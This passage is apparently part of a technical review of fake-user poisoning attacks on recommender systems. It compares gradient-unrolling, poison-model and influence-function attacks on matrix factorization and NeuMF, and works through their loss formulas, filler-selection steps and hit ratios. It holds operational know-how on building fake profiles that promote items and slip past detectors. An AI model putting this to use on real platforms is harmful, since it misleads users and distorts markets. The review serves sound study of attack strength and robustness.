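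The criticism of the method's accuracy still holds because the method drops interactions. The synthetic test shows that tracing effects through more of the training run can help considerably. On Gowalla check-in data, Tang and colleagues' unrolled attack also outperformed the older approximation in most cases.

### Newer ways to compute the gradient

Full unrolling needs much less memory now than it did in 2020. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, which applies checkpointing recursively. It splits the training run into $k$ segments, saves the model at the start of each, and splits a segment again when the backward pass reaches it. For 1,000 steps and $k=10$, it holds about 30 versions of the model and runs the training about four times. Each repetition must use the same data order and the same random choices.

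Engstrom and colleagues also found that exact gradients through standard training runs are often infinite and generally unhelpful, because small changes in the data can make the result jump erratically. They reduced the problem with changes such as making the networks wider and scaling down their outputs. Their poisoning attack then lowered an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92 to 78 percent, while the best earlier attack lowered it only to 91 percent. They did not test recommenders. An attacker could smooth the surrogate's training in the same way but would have no control over how the victim trains its model.

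*Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling* avoids storing the run by carrying derivatives forward during training along a few randomly chosen directions. Unlike truncated unrolling, this gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average. But the estimate is likely to be noisy for fake data, since 100 fake users and 300 items already give 30,000 entries to optimize.

Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, use a rougher gradient. They train a neural network to generate fake users for recommenders that also use details such as age and occupation. Ideally, they would retrain the surrogate on each new batch of fake users and then unroll one step. Instead, they keep the surrogate frozen between batches and take several update steps from there. They acknowledge that this doesn't recover the exact gradient but report comparable results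 with much less computation. Their surrogate takes ratings as input, so a fake rating has a direct effect even before any unrolling.

After training the surrogate, Xie and colleagues shift its parameters a small distance in the direction that most weakens the attack, and compute the gradient for the fake data there. This takes one extra backward pass per update. The shift is meant to produce fake users that still work when the victim differs from the surrogate, but they also tested it with WRMF as both surrogate and victim.

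On MovieLens-1M, with fake users equal to 1 percent of real ones, the fraction of real users with at least one of five target films in their top 20 was 0.0614 without an attack, 0.0672 with PGA, 0.0743 with Tang and colleagues' attack and 0.0783 with the shifted gradient added. Compared with no attack, PGA reached about 35 more of the 6,014 users, Tang and colleagues' attack about 78 more, and the shifted version about 102 more.

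The reported spreads over ten runs range from 0.002 to 0.005, so the last improvement could be chance. The advantage over PGA is larger, but PGA also uses a different objective and random fillers, so the better gradient may account for only part of it. Xie and colleagues' estimate of the computation includes only one forward and one backward pass for the fake-data gradient, which suggests that they unrolled very few steps.

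## Poisoning neural collaborative filtering

Unrolling works for any model that trains by gradient descent, including NeuMF, a neural collaborative filtering model that runs matrix factorization and a multilayer perceptron side by side. Huang and colleagues designed their 2021 attack for NeuMF. They train their own NeuMF model to recommend the target item, then use its predictions to choose fillers for the fake users. They never compute how the trained model would respond to a change in a fake rating, as unrolling does.

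### What stops the matrix-factorization formulas

PGA's gradient relies on an explicit formula for an item's vector. With the user vectors fixed, a predicted rating in matrix factorization is linear in $y_i$, so the stationarity condition for $y_i$ is a linear equation. Write $q_{ui}$ for NeuMF's score before the sigmoid $\sigma$. If training penalizes large embeddings, the condition for one of an item's two embeddings becomes

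$$\lambda y_i = \sum_u \big(r_{ui}-\sigma(q_{ui})\big)\,\frac{\partial q_{ui}}{\partial y_i}$$

where the sum covers the users who interacted with the item and those who enter training as sampled zeros. The embedding now also sits inside the sigmoid. In the perceptron branch, the derivative on the right depends on which hidden units are positive, and that depends on $y_i$ too. No rearrangement isolates $y_i$. The condition also contains the layer weights, which every interaction in the dataset helps to train.

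PGA's shortcut can't be used here because it needs a closed form. Differentiation is still possible with the implicit-function formula, which doesn't need a closed form but does assume that training has reached a minimum.

NeuMF's discrete inputs are a further obstacle. Poisoning attacks on image classifiers can adjust pixels gradually, but NeuMF takes a user ID and an item ID, which have no intermediate values. Huang and colleagues point out that gradients therefore disappear at the input layer. This is only a partial obstacle, because an interaction enters NeuMF as a label and the log loss varies smoothly with the label, so an attacker could optimize the labels instead. Huang and colleagues consider this option too, writing the attack as a bilevel problem over one fake user's continuous ratings, but they reject it mainly because it would require too much retraining.

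Retraining NeuMF is also noisy. A small change to a fake rating may affect the scores less than a new random start does, so it is hard to tell whether the change helped. For stable measurements, Huang and colleagues trained and evaluated the victim model 30 times and averaged the results. With ten target items, each average hit ratio summarizes about 300 trained models. Unrolling avoids the noise by differentiating a single training run, but its gradient may suit that run better than the site's own run.

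### A loss based on the last item in the list

To replace the hit ratio, Huang and colleagues compare the target with the lowest-scoring item on each real user's list. The loss for user $u$ is

$$\ell_u = \max\Big\{\min_{i\in\Gamma_u}\log \hat s_{ui} - \log \hat s_{ut},\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

and the attacker adds it up over all real users who have not interacted with the target. Suppose the tenth item on someone's list scores 0.6. If the target scores 0.03, the loss is $\log 20$, or about 3. If the target scores 0.3, the loss is about 0.69. With $\kappa=0$, it stops at zero once the target enters the list, so the optimizer gains nothing by pushing the item to first place. The S-attack's loss, which counts all ten comparisons, does reward that.

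The experiments use $\kappa=1$, so the loss keeps falling until the target scores $e$ (about 2.7) times as much as the last item on the list. Scores can't exceed 1, so this is impossible for any user whose last item scores above 0.37. For those users, the loss keeps falling as the target's score rises, even after the target has entered the list. The loss in the printed formula also has no slope while the target is itself the last item, because the two logarithms are then equal.

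The logarithm gives the loss a useful slope even when the target is far from the list. With respect to the target's score before the sigmoid, the slope is $-(1-\hat s_{ut})$, which is $-0.97$ for a user whose score for the target is 0.03 after the sigmoid and $-0.7$ for one whose score is 0.3. The slope is therefore steepest for the users least inclined toward the item. Li, Di and Chen (2022), in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, criticize existing attacks for this kind of emphasis, because effort spent on users who are hard to sway could have won over others more easily.

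### Building fake users with a poison model

The attacker's copy of NeuMF, which Huang and colleagues call the poison model, has the same structure and settings as the victim. The attack builds one fake user at a time:

1. Create a fake user who has interacted only with the target, and add this user to the data.
2. Train a new poison model from a random start with NeuMF's ordinary loss.
3. Continue training with the attack loss added, adjusting all the model's parameters.
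4. Compute the model's score for the fake user on every item, and multiply each score by that item's selection probability.
5. Take the $n$ items with the highest results, leaving out the target, as fillers. Multiply each one's selection probability by a constant $\delta$ below 1.
6. Add the finished fake user to the data and go back to step 1.

If the site collects star ratings, the attacker draws each filler item's rating from a normal distribution fitted to real ratings, as in the S-attack. If the site collects implicit feedback, the attacker only has to choose the items.

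With the default weights, step 3 minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} + \sum_u \ell_u + 0.01\,\|\hat s_v\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\hat s_v$ lists the fake user's predicted scores. Keeping $\mathcal{L}$ in the sum stops the model from recommending the target to everyone at the cost of all accuracy. The site would never deploy such a model, so its predictions would be a poor guide to what the site's own training produces. Huang and colleagues set the weights so that the attack loss and the loss on held-out data start at roughly the same size.

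In their bilevel version, the last term contains the fake user's actual ratings. They replace those with predicted scores to avoid higher-order gradients. Backpropagation then runs only from the loss to the poison model's parameters, so the attacker never computes a derivative with respect to a fake rating.

This takes far less retraining than adjusting ratings step by step. On MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users and 1,682 films, an attack size of 5 percent means 47 fake users and therefore 47 training runs. On MovieLens-1M, the researchers generated five fake users at a time, which cut the number of runs from about 300 to 60.

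The selection probability acts as a weight, since the attack always takes the items with the highest product of selection probability and predicted score. It starts at 1 for every item. With $\delta=0.9$, an item chosen five times keeps 59 percent of its predicted score in later rounds. This is meant to spread the fillers over more of the catalog, so that the target becomes associated with many items. It also helps keep the attack from repeatedly choosing the same fillers because of odd predictions from an unlucky training run.

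### Why a high predicted score might mark a good filler

A trained recommender usually gives high scores to items that a user has interacted with. Huang and colleagues reason in reverse that if a model already recommends the target item widely, the items it scores highly for a fake user are probably ones that such a user would have rated in the model's training data. Adding those interactions to the real data should then push the site's model toward recommending the target widely too.

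However, there may be no set of fake users that leads to that state. Step 3 adjusts every parameter, including the real users' embeddings, so it can easily put the target item on a person's list by moving that person's embedding toward the item. Fake users can't move real users' embeddings directly. The ordinary loss keeps those embeddings near positions that fit the users' histories, but it doesn't prevent the poison model from moving them toward the target.

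The attack loss sums over real users, so it also never contains the fake user's embedding. By step 4, that embedding reflects one interaction with the target, some sampled zeros and a small penalty on the fake user's predicted scores. The scores therefore estimate what else someone who likes the target would like, in a model that has moved the target closer to many people's tastes. This is a sensible way to pick fillers, but it does not estimate how much any one filler would raise the target's hit ratio.

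A third difficulty is that, under the log loss, training on an interaction changes the model in proportion to the error, $1-\hat s_{vj}$. If the poison model already gives an item a score of 0.95 for the fake user, the error is 0.05. If the score is 0.10, the error is 0.90, which is 18 times as large. Choosing the highest-scoring items therefore selects the interactions that would change the poison model least. These interactions are consistent with the model the attacker wants, which is some evidence in their favor, but the site starts training from a random model, and adding them doesn't guarantee that it will reach the one the attacker wants.

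### Ablations on MovieLens-100K

The experiments use MovieLens with every rating converted to 1, and each fake user interacts with the target and 30 filler items. At an attack size of 5 percent, HR@10 for random targets rose from 0.0025 to 0.0151, or from about 2 users to 14. With randomly chosen fillers, it reached 0.0078, or about 7 users. About 5 of the 12 additional users come from the fake users' interactions with the target, and the other 7 from choosing better fillers, so the poison model's predictions contain useful information on this dataset.

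Huang and colleagues then stopped requiring fake users to rate the target. Each attack picked 31 items by its own rule. At 5 percent, their attack's HR@10 fell to 0.0064, or about 6 users, while random, bandwagon and PGA fake users stayed at 0.0024 or 0.0025. At 0.5 percent, their attack reached only 0.0028. They conclude that their attack stays effective when fake users don't rate the target, and suggest attackers could use this to avoid detectors that look for a heavily rated item.

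The result does not show that the fillers promote the target by themselves. The test gave each fake user the 31 items with the highest predictions, and nothing in the description excludes the target. The poison model may well rank the target near the top, especially if step 1 still gave each fake user an interaction with it. A random fake user has only about a 1 in 54 chance of picking the target, so fewer than one of the 47 would be expected to have it. The test also set $\delta$ to 1, which turns off the diversity adjustment and may explain some of the fall from 0.0151. A cleaner test would exclude the target from every fake user's items and leave $\delta$ unchanged.

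A separate experiment on MovieLens-100K varied $\delta$ while keeping the target in every profile. The attack worked best near 0.9 and did worse at 1, so some variety among fillers helps. At 0.9, one film still appeared in 13 of the fake profiles for the target that the researchers examined. Its weight had dropped to 0.28 when it was last chosen, so the model must have scored it much higher than the films it displaced.

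Huang and colleagues recommend a smaller $\delta$ for sparser data. On Last.fm, a music dataset with 701 users and 1,594 artists, they used 0.3, and no filler appeared more than twice. With fake users equal to 5 percent of real users, the 35 fake profiles had 1,050 places for fillers, so they must have included at least 525 different artists, or a third of the catalog. A filler's score then matters much less, because the attack soon runs out of artists that the model scores highly. Consistent with this, the attack did only slightly better than random fillers, with an HR@10 of 0.0243 against 0.0216, or about 17 users against 15.

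The number of fillers had no consistent effect. For unpopular targets on MovieLens-100K, the hit ratio rose until 20 fillers and then fell as the number increased from 10 to 50. On Last.fm, it fell and then rose. Huang and colleagues suggest that too few fillers limit a fake user's influence, while too many bring in useless or competing items. That could explain the MovieLens-100K result but not the Last.fm one. Both experiments appear to use the default attack size of 1 percent. At that size, the attack with 30 fillers reached fewer than two users on average in either dataset, so the differences between filler counts are small and give only weak evidence for an optimal number.

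### An independent test against NeuMF

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, tested the attack on Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins by 29,858 users. They added fake users equal to 1 percent of the real ones and promoted five unpopular places that had appeared in nobody's top 50. They ran the attacks without access to the victim's architecture or parameters. These are the average hit ratios over five runs with NeuMF as the victim:

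| Attack | HR@50 | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Poison model | 0.047% | 14 |
| Tang and colleagues' unrolled attack | 0.210% | 63 |
| Random fillers | 0.404% | 121 |
| Bandwagon | 0.887% | 265 |

The poison-model attack, which was designed for NeuMF, did worst against it. The bandwagon attack, which uses popular items as fillers and needs no model, put the target on about 19 times as many lists. The spread between runs, 0.017 percentage points for the poison-model attack and 0.26 for bandwagon, is too small to explain the gap. Against matrix factorization, the poison-model attack did better, at 0.201 percent compared with 0.148 percent for random fillers and 0.120 percent for bandwagon.

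The settings may explain part of the failure. Zhang and colleagues took them from the original publications, but Huang and colleagues had chosen $\delta$ separately for each dataset. Gowalla's table is 99.92 percent empty, compared with about 94 percent for MovieLens-100K. A $\delta$ suited to films could concentrate the fillers too heavily among Gowalla's 40,981 places. Still, an attacker who has to tune $\delta$ needs a way to measure success before registering the accounts, and the poison model's own predictions don't provide one.

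Generating the fake users also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues report that it took hours on a data-center GPU for Gowalla, and several days for a news dataset with 141,920 users. The simple recipes took seconds. Tang and colleagues' attack ran out of memory on the news dataset.

### An influence function for neural collaborative filtering

Huang and colleagues did not test the S-attack on NeuMF because it would have required deriving an influence function for neural collaborative filtering, which they left to future work. Cheng and colleagues had already published one in 2018, to explain recommendations. They divide the model's parameters into embeddings $e$ and layer weights $w$, then add the effects of removing a rating on each part:

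$$\Delta\hat r_{ut} \approx \frac{1}{n'}\,\nabla_e\hat r_{ut}^\top H_e^{-1}\nabla_e\ell \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_w\hat r_{ut}^\top H_w^{-1}\nabla_w\ell$$

The first Hessian covers only the $n'$ ratings that involve user $u$ or item $t$, because only those train the two embeddings directly. All $n$ ratings train the layer weights. On MovieLens-1M, $n'$ is usually a few hundred and $n$ about a million, so Cheng and colleagues drop the second term. With 64 factors, this cut the time for one prediction from 587 seconds to about 4. They tested a network with only the perceptron branch but write that the method also applies to other forms of neural collaborative filtering.

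An attacker can't drop the second term when choosing fillers. The first term is zero because a fake user's rating of a filler shares neither a user nor an item with a real user's prediction for the target. Without the second term, every filler's computed influence on the target would be zero, as in PGA under pure promotion.

Keeping the second term would take little computation. The perceptron configuration described earlier, with widths of 32, 16 and 8, has fewer than 2,000 weights, so a computer can invert $H_w$ directly. One filler changes any single prediction only slightly through these weights, but it changes predictions for all real users at once. The formula still omits the indirect effect of a filler changing the fake user's embedding, which then changes the target's embedding. Capturing that effect requires the full Hessian or several steps of unrolling.

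More recently, Zhu, Jiang and Chai also used an influence function against neural recommenders. Their attack, MDPAttack, repeatedly adjusts template-based fake profiles by combining the influence function with the fast gradient sign method, which moves each value by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient. A diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic data by removing noise, makes the ratings resemble real ones. They report that the profiles promote items about as well as those of leading attacks and are hard to distinguish from real users, so the improvement is mostly in concealment.

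### What unrolling adds in NeuMF

Because the log loss is smooth in its labels, an attacker can unroll NeuMF's training without changing its inputs. For a user-item pair with label $r$ and pre-sigmoid score $q$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is $(\sigma(q)-r)\nabla q$. Suppose the attacker raises the label for fake user $v$ and filler $j$ slightly. One training step with step size $\eta$ then changes the target's score for real user $u$ at the rate

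$$\frac{\partial q_{ut}}{\partial \tilde r_{vj}} \approx \eta\,\nabla q_{ut}^\top \nabla q_{vj}$$

In matrix factorization, the two gradients involve different users and different items, so they share no parameters and their inner product is zero. In NeuMF, both scores use the same layers. The output weights alone contribute $\phi_{ut}^\top\phi_{vj}$ to the product, which is the inner product of the two pairs' representations just before the output. A filler can therefore help the target after a single step if the network represents the two pairs similarly. Its effect through the fake user's embedding still takes at least two steps, as in matrix factorization.

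Negative sampling causes another mismatch. A fake user with 31 interactions adds about 124 sampled zeros to each pass over the data, drawn from the other 1,651 films in MovieLens-100K. Any particular zero appears in about one pass in 13, but an interaction appears in every pass, so changing a 0 to a 1 also makes that user-film pair about 13 times as frequent in training. A gradient that accounts only for the change in label leaves out this change in frequency, much as Tang and colleagues' gradient leaves out the change in WRMF's weights.

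### Two NeuMF variants with side features

In September 2025, Wang and Du applied unrolling to two models they call NeuMF variants. Their generator network produces only the ratings, and they copy side features, such as age, from real users. To get a gradient, they train the attacker's copy of the recommender for three steps of 1,024 ratings each and differentiate through all three. These steps cover about 3 percent of one pass through MovieLens-100K, so the gradient reflects only a brief part of training.

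Both variants differ considerably from the original NeuMF. They have no factorization branch, and they predict star ratings with a squared-error loss. They also compute a user's representation from that user's whole rating vector instead of looking up an embedding by ID. A fake rating is therefore an input as well as a label, which removes the discrete-input problem on the user side. Fake users also help train the network that turns every real user's ratings into a representation, so they can influence those representations in a way that plain NeuMF doesn't allow.

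In the direct-fusion variant, the network joins the ratings and side features and processes them together. In the dual-branch variant, it transforms them separately and adds the results, but also sends the side features straight to the final layers. Wang and Du expected the direct version to be easier to attack because its predictions depend more on the ratings. Their best reported results agree:

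| Data | HR@5, direct fusion | HR@5, dual branch |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.1336 | 0.0046 |
| MovieLens-1M, a sample of 604 users | 0.4087 | 0.0034 |

For MovieLens-100K, the attack used 50 fake users with at most 36 ratings each, an attack size of about 5 percent. None of the dataset's five possible targets had appeared in any user's top five before the attack.

The bypass may not explain the large gap between the variants, because they also represent items differently. The direct version computes an item's representation from its features, while the dual-branch version looks it up by ID. When items with similar features share part of their representation, a fake rating of one can shift the representation of another. Testing a model that changed only the route for user features would separate the two explanations.

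The attack was also unreliable. Wang and Du tested the fake users at six points during the generator's training, and at most of those points they had little or no effect on the NeuMF variants. The table shows the results from the successful points. An attacker who can't test on the real site would have to guess when to stop training, so the expected effect is much smaller than the table shows.

They also removed the side features from their generated users and added the ratings to plain NeuMF, but the attack failed. They attribute the failure to a mismatch, since the surrogate used side features and the victim didn't. Their other experiments support this explanation, because plain NeuMF was not generally hard to poison. Generators without side features, trained against a matrix-factorization surrogate (WRMF), reached an HR@5 between 0.036 and 0.231 on it for one MovieLens-100K target. The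 WRMF surrogate therefore produced more effective fake users for plain NeuMF than the neural surrogate with side features did.

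## How much promotion small fractions of fake users achieve

Published hit ratios for attacks of the same size can differ by a factor of nearly 70. With fake users equal to 5 percent of the real ones, Fang and colleagues got the average target item into the top-10 lists of 60 to 68 percent of real users when attacking matrix factorization. Huang and colleagues reached only 1.0 to 2.4 percent when attacking NeuMF. Both studies gave the attacker all the ratings and the victim model's settings, and both chose targets at random.

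The table also includes two results from Tang and colleagues, who computed fake users on WRMF and used them to promote rarely visited places in Gowalla check-in data.

| Study | Dataset | Victim | Attack size (fake users) | List length | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after | Real users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yelp | Matrix factorization, star ratings | 0.5% (58) | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.2262 | 2,609 of 11,534 |
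| | Yelp | Same | 5% (577) | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.6813 | 7,858 |
| | Amazon music | Same | 0.5% (44) | 10 | 0.0017 | 0.1521 | 1,345 of 8,844 |
| | Amazon music | Same | 5% (442) | 10 | 0.0017 | 0.6021 | 5,325 |
| Huang and colleagues | MovieLens-100K | NeuMF | 5% (47) | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0151 | 14 of 943 |
| | MovieLens-1M | NeuMF | 5% (302) | 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0099 | 60 of 6,040 |
| | Last.fm | NeuMF | 5% (35) | 10 | 0.0024 | 0.0243 | 17 of 701 |
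| Tang and colleagues | Gowalla, five unpopular targets | WRMF | 1% (131) | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0183 | 240 of 13,100 |
| | Same | NeuMF | 1% (131) | 50 | 0.0018 | 0.0175 | 229 |

The first two studies each call one of their datasets "Music", but one is Amazon's product ratings and the other is Last.fm's data on which artists people tagged.

The Gowalla rows use an easier measure, which counts a hit if any of the five targets appears in a user's top 50. List length alone can change the hit ratio considerably. For unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, at an attack size of 1 percent, Huang and colleagues measured a hit ratio of 0.0012 with lists of 5 films, 0.0019 with lists of 10 and 0.0042 with lists of 20.

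On Yelp, 58 fake users reached about 2,600 people, or 45 additional real users per fake user. On MovieLens-100K, 47 fake users raised the number of people reached from about 2 to 14, or about a quarter of an additional real user per fake user.

The two studies also differ in how the effect grows with attack size. On Yelp, raising the attack size from 0.3 to 0.5 percent adds 23 fake accounts, which gained an average of about 80 real users each. Raising it from 1 to 3 percent adds 231 accounts, which gained about 5 each. On MovieLens-100K, the gain was nearly proportional to the number of fake users, and at 0.5 percent (5 accounts) it was less than one real user.

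### Why the two studies differ

Attack quality explains little of the gap, because the results also differed widely for PGA, which both studies ran at an attack size of 5 percent. Its hit ratio was 0.57 on Amazon music and 0.64 on Yelp in the first study, but between 0.006 and 0.021 on the three datasets in the second.

The number of honest ratings that the fake ones must outweigh looks like a better explanation. An average item has about 6 ratings in the Amazon data and 20 in the Yelp data, so with 5 percent fake users, a typical target gets about 77 fake ratings for each honest one on Amazon and 29 on Yelp. An average film on MovieLens-100K has 59 honest ratings, so 47 fake users add only 0.8 fake ratings for each honest one. The ratio is about 1.1 on MovieLens-1M and 1.5 on Last.fm.

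Huang and colleagues' experiments with unpopular targets contradict this explanation. On MovieLens-100K, these targets are films with fewer than 6 ratings, so 47 fake users outnumber the honest raters by more than 9 to 1. With 0.5 percent fake users on Yelp, they outnumber a target's honest raters by only about 3 to 1 on average, yet the hit ratio was 0.2262, compared with 0.0206 for the unpopular films. On MovieLens-1M, where the unpopular films have fewer than 10 ratings, 302 fake users outnumber the honest raters by at least 33 to 1. That ratio is higher than Yelp's with 5 percent fake users, but the attack reached only 0.6 percent of users.

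The two victim models also treat blank cells differently. Fang and colleagues train on observed ratings only, so a person who has never rated the target has no effect on its vector. Suppose that $\lambda=1$, that every user, real or fake, has a single latent factor of 2, and that a Yelp business has 20 honest ratings averaging 3.5 stars. Its predicted rating is then about 3.46 for everyone. If 58 fake users give it 5 stars, the prediction rises to

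$$2\times\frac{58\times5\times2+20\times3.5\times2}{1+78\times4}\approx 4.60$$

With 577 fake users, the prediction rises to 4.95. In this model, a business needs a high average rating to get onto people's lists, and a modest number of fake ratings can produce one. Each additional account gains less as the attack grows, probably because the prediction can't go far above 5. Real models have many factors, so fake users have less influence over people whose tastes differ from theirs.

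NeuMF also trains on blanks, sampling four as zeros for every interaction in each pass over the data. On MovieLens-100K, a rarely watched film would appear in about 250 of the zeros sampled for real users and in 47 positive examples from the fake users. If the model gave every user the same score for the film, the score that minimizes the log loss would be $47/(47+250)$, or about 0.16. But NeuMF has a separate embedding for each user, so it can give the film a high score for the fake users and a score below 0.16 for the real users.

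With implicit data, an item's score depends heavily on how many people chose it, and each fake user can add only one to that count. On MovieLens-100K, the unpopular films have at most 52 interactions after the attack, fewer than the average film has before it.

This account makes a rough prediction. If the fillers are random, the attack should give the target about as much exposure as a genuine item with the same number of interactions. Since every list has ten places, the average HR@10 over a whole catalog is 10 divided by the number of items. Huang and colleagues' results for unpopular targets, with random fillers and an attack size of 5 percent, are close to the prediction:

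| Dataset | Target's interactions after the attack | Average item's interactions | Target's HR@10 after the attack | Average item's HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | At most 52 | 59 | 0.0025 | 0.0059 |
| MovieLens-1M | At most 311 | 270 | 0.0024 | 0.0027 |
| Last.fm | 45 or 46 | 23 | 0.0118 | 0.0063 |

A comparison of three datasets shows why data density matters. The share of users who rate the average item equals the fraction of filled cells in the rating matrix, which is 6.3 percent on MovieLens-100K, 0.17 percent on Yelp and 0.06 percent in the Amazon data. An attack size of 5 percent would make a film on MovieLens-100K about as popular as the average film, but it would give a business on Yelp about 29 times the average number of raters. Three datasets are a small sample, and averages hide how unevenly recommenders distribute exposure.

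Sparse data would therefore make an attack on NeuMF easier too, but probably not enough to produce hit ratios like those on Yelp. Zhang, Cao and colleagues' test on Gowalla used about 299 fake users, while the average place had about 24 visitors, but the best attack got a target place into the 50-place recommendation lists of only 0.9 percent of NeuMF's users.

The neural network itself doesn't seem to cause the lower hit ratio. WRMF has no neural network, but it also fits blanks as zeros. With the same fake users on Gowalla, unpopular targets reached 0.0183 on WRMF and 0.0175 on NeuMF. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar match on MovieLens-100K, using matrix factorization trained with Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), a loss that pushes each item a user has chosen above items the user has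 not. PGA's HR@10 for unpopular targets was 0.0115 on this model and 0.0122 on NeuMF.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that most of the gap comes from how the models treat blanks, and some from density. None of these studies tests this directly by training both kinds of matrix factorization on the same data with the same fake users. Tang and colleagues write that implicit feedback is much more common than explicit feedback in real systems. If so, the lower hit ratios are the better guide to how much promotion fake users would achieve on most sites.

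### How much choosing the fillers adds

Fake users in all the attacks in these two studies rate the target, so some of the promotion would happen with any fillers. Huang and colleagues' random attack gives an estimate of that part. In the table below, the last column divides the random attack's gain over no attack by the gain of their own poison-model attack, at an attack size of 5 percent:

| Dataset | Targets | HR@10, random fillers | HR@10, poison model | Share of the gain from random fillers |
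|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Random | 0.0078 | 0.0151 | 42% |
| MovieLens-100K | Unpopular | 0.0025 | 0.0206 | 12% |
| MovieLens-1M | Random | 0.0069 | 0.0099 | 63% |
| MovieLens-1M | Unpopular | 0.0024 | 0.0060 | 40% |
| Last.fm | Random | 0.0216 | 0.0243 | 88% |
| Last.fm | Unpopular | 0.0118 | 0.0161 | 73% |

Better fillers helped most with unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, where they reached about 17 more people than the 2 reached by the random attack. For random targets on Last.fm, they reached about 2 more than the random attack's 15. That difference, 0.0027 in average hit ratio, is small compared with the variation among individual artists, whose hit ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.01 under either attack. Both attacks promoted the same artists, so comparing the attacks artist by artist might still show a consistent advantage, but Huang and colleagues report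 only how many artists gained from each attack.

Hand-designed attacks sometimes did better than an optimized one. For random targets on MovieLens-1M, PGA reached 0.0060, compared with 0.0069 for the random attack and 0.0080 for the bandwagon attack. PGA also uses random fillers, and the star ratings it computes don't matter on implicit data, so there is little reason to expect it to beat the random attack.

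Fang and colleagues did not include an attack with random fillers and ratings drawn from each item's distribution, which would have been the natural baseline for theirs. PGA, with its random fillers, is the nearest substitute. These are PGA's gains over no attack as a share of the S-attack's:

| Attack size | Yelp | Amazon music |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 72% | 62% |
| 1% | 94% | 70% |
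| 3% | 91% | 88% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% |

Optimization helped most when the attacker had few accounts. With 35 fake users on Yelp, the S-attack reached about 740 people and PGA about 260. With 577 fake users, the S-attack reached about 7,860 and PGA about 7,430. This fits the example above, where a few hundred five-star ratings bring the predicted rating close to the maximum whatever else the fake users rate. The comparison is imperfect because PGA also rates its fillers differently.

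### Popular and unpopular targets

Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are much harder to promote, while Huang and colleagues write that unpopular items gain much more than random ones. These conclusions are compatible because Tang and colleagues consider how many people see the item, and Huang and colleagues consider how many times larger that number becomes.

Tang and colleagues divided Gowalla's places by number of visits. Head items are the top 5 percent, upper-torso items the next 20 percent, lower-torso items the next 25 percent, and tail items the bottom half. They attacked five places from each group with 131 fake users:

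| Target popularity | WRMF, HR@50 before and after | Users gained | NeuMF, HR@50 before and after | Users gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.1014 to 0.1405 | 512 | 0.1177 to 0.1254 | 101 |
| Upper torso | 0.0345 to 0.0590 | 321 | 0.0287 to 0.0577 | 380 |
| Lower torso | 0.0070 to 0.0287 | 284 | 0.0106 to 0.0264 | 207 |
| Tail | 0.0005 to 0.0183 | 233 | 0.0018 to 0.0175 | 206 |

On WRMF, the attack multiplied the tail items' hit ratio by 37 and the head items' by only 1.4. But the tail items were recommended to far fewer users after the attack than the head items were before it. On all six recommenders for which Tang and colleagues report these results, less popular items had lower hit ratios after the attack.

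Which items gained the most users depended on the model. On WRMF, head items gained the most. One likely reason is that a popular item sits just below the cutoff on many users' lists, so a small rise in its score is enough. Tang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items have latent vectors farther from those of normal users. On NeuMF, however, tail items gained about twice as many users as head items. Each group had only five items, so the choice of items may account for some of these differences.

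Huang and colleagues' results are also mixed. On MovieLens-100K, their attack gained about 19 users for unpopular films and 12 for random ones. On MovieLens-1M, random films gained about 50 users and unpopular ones 34 to 36. Random targets also gained more on Last.fm, with about 15 users compared with 11. Huang and colleagues argue that unpopular items gain more because few related items compete with them for the same places. That could explain the result on MovieLens-100K but not the other two.

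Multiples can be misleading when the starting hit ratio is tiny. Fang and colleagues emphasize that 0.5 percent of fake users raised the hit ratio on Yelp by 150 times, from about 17 people to 2,609. The average HR@10 over all 25,229 businesses is 10 divided by 25,229, or about 0.0004, so the ten targets in their experiment started with nearly four times the average exposure. If ten other targets had started at the average and ended at the same hit ratio, the multiple would have been about 570, even though the attack would have reached the same number of people.

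For unpopular artists on Last.fm, Huang and colleagues report an increase of more than 50 times. The average number of people reached rose from 0.2 to about 11. The multiple is uncertain because the printed baseline of 0.0003 is rounded and could be anything from 0.00025 to 0.00035. On MovieLens-100K, the attack reached more people than on Last.fm, but no multiple can be calculated because the unpopular films started at zero.

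### Attacks with a handful of fake users

An attack size of 1 percent would require 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, tried to promote items with 0.05 to 0.1 percent instead. Their attack uses a second item, the trigger, which should be easier to recommend to the intended audience than the target item. Fake users interact with both so that the recommender learns to associate the two items.

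To find a trigger, the attacker takes one optimization step toward promoting each candidate item on a WRMF surrogate and picks the item whose loss falls the most. The attacker then optimizes the fake profiles to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}$$

while keeping both items in every profile. The default is $\alpha=0.5$. Testing all 20,679 items in an Amazon book dataset took about 3.4 hours. Testing only the 500 most popular took 8 minutes and kept 95 percent of the hit ratio.

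The main experiments measure HR@20 within a chosen group of similar users. On the book data, an attack size of 0.1 percent means ten fake users, because Mao and colleagues calculate it from the half of the users that the attacker sees. These ten raised the hit ratio on WRMF from zero to 1.14 percent, while Tang and colleagues' attack left it at zero. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the group had 1,050 members and that the target item entered the top 20 for 12 of them. The same count was 8 on each of two neural recommenders, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. With five fake users, it was 4 on WRMF, 1 on ItemAE and 5 on Mult-VAE.

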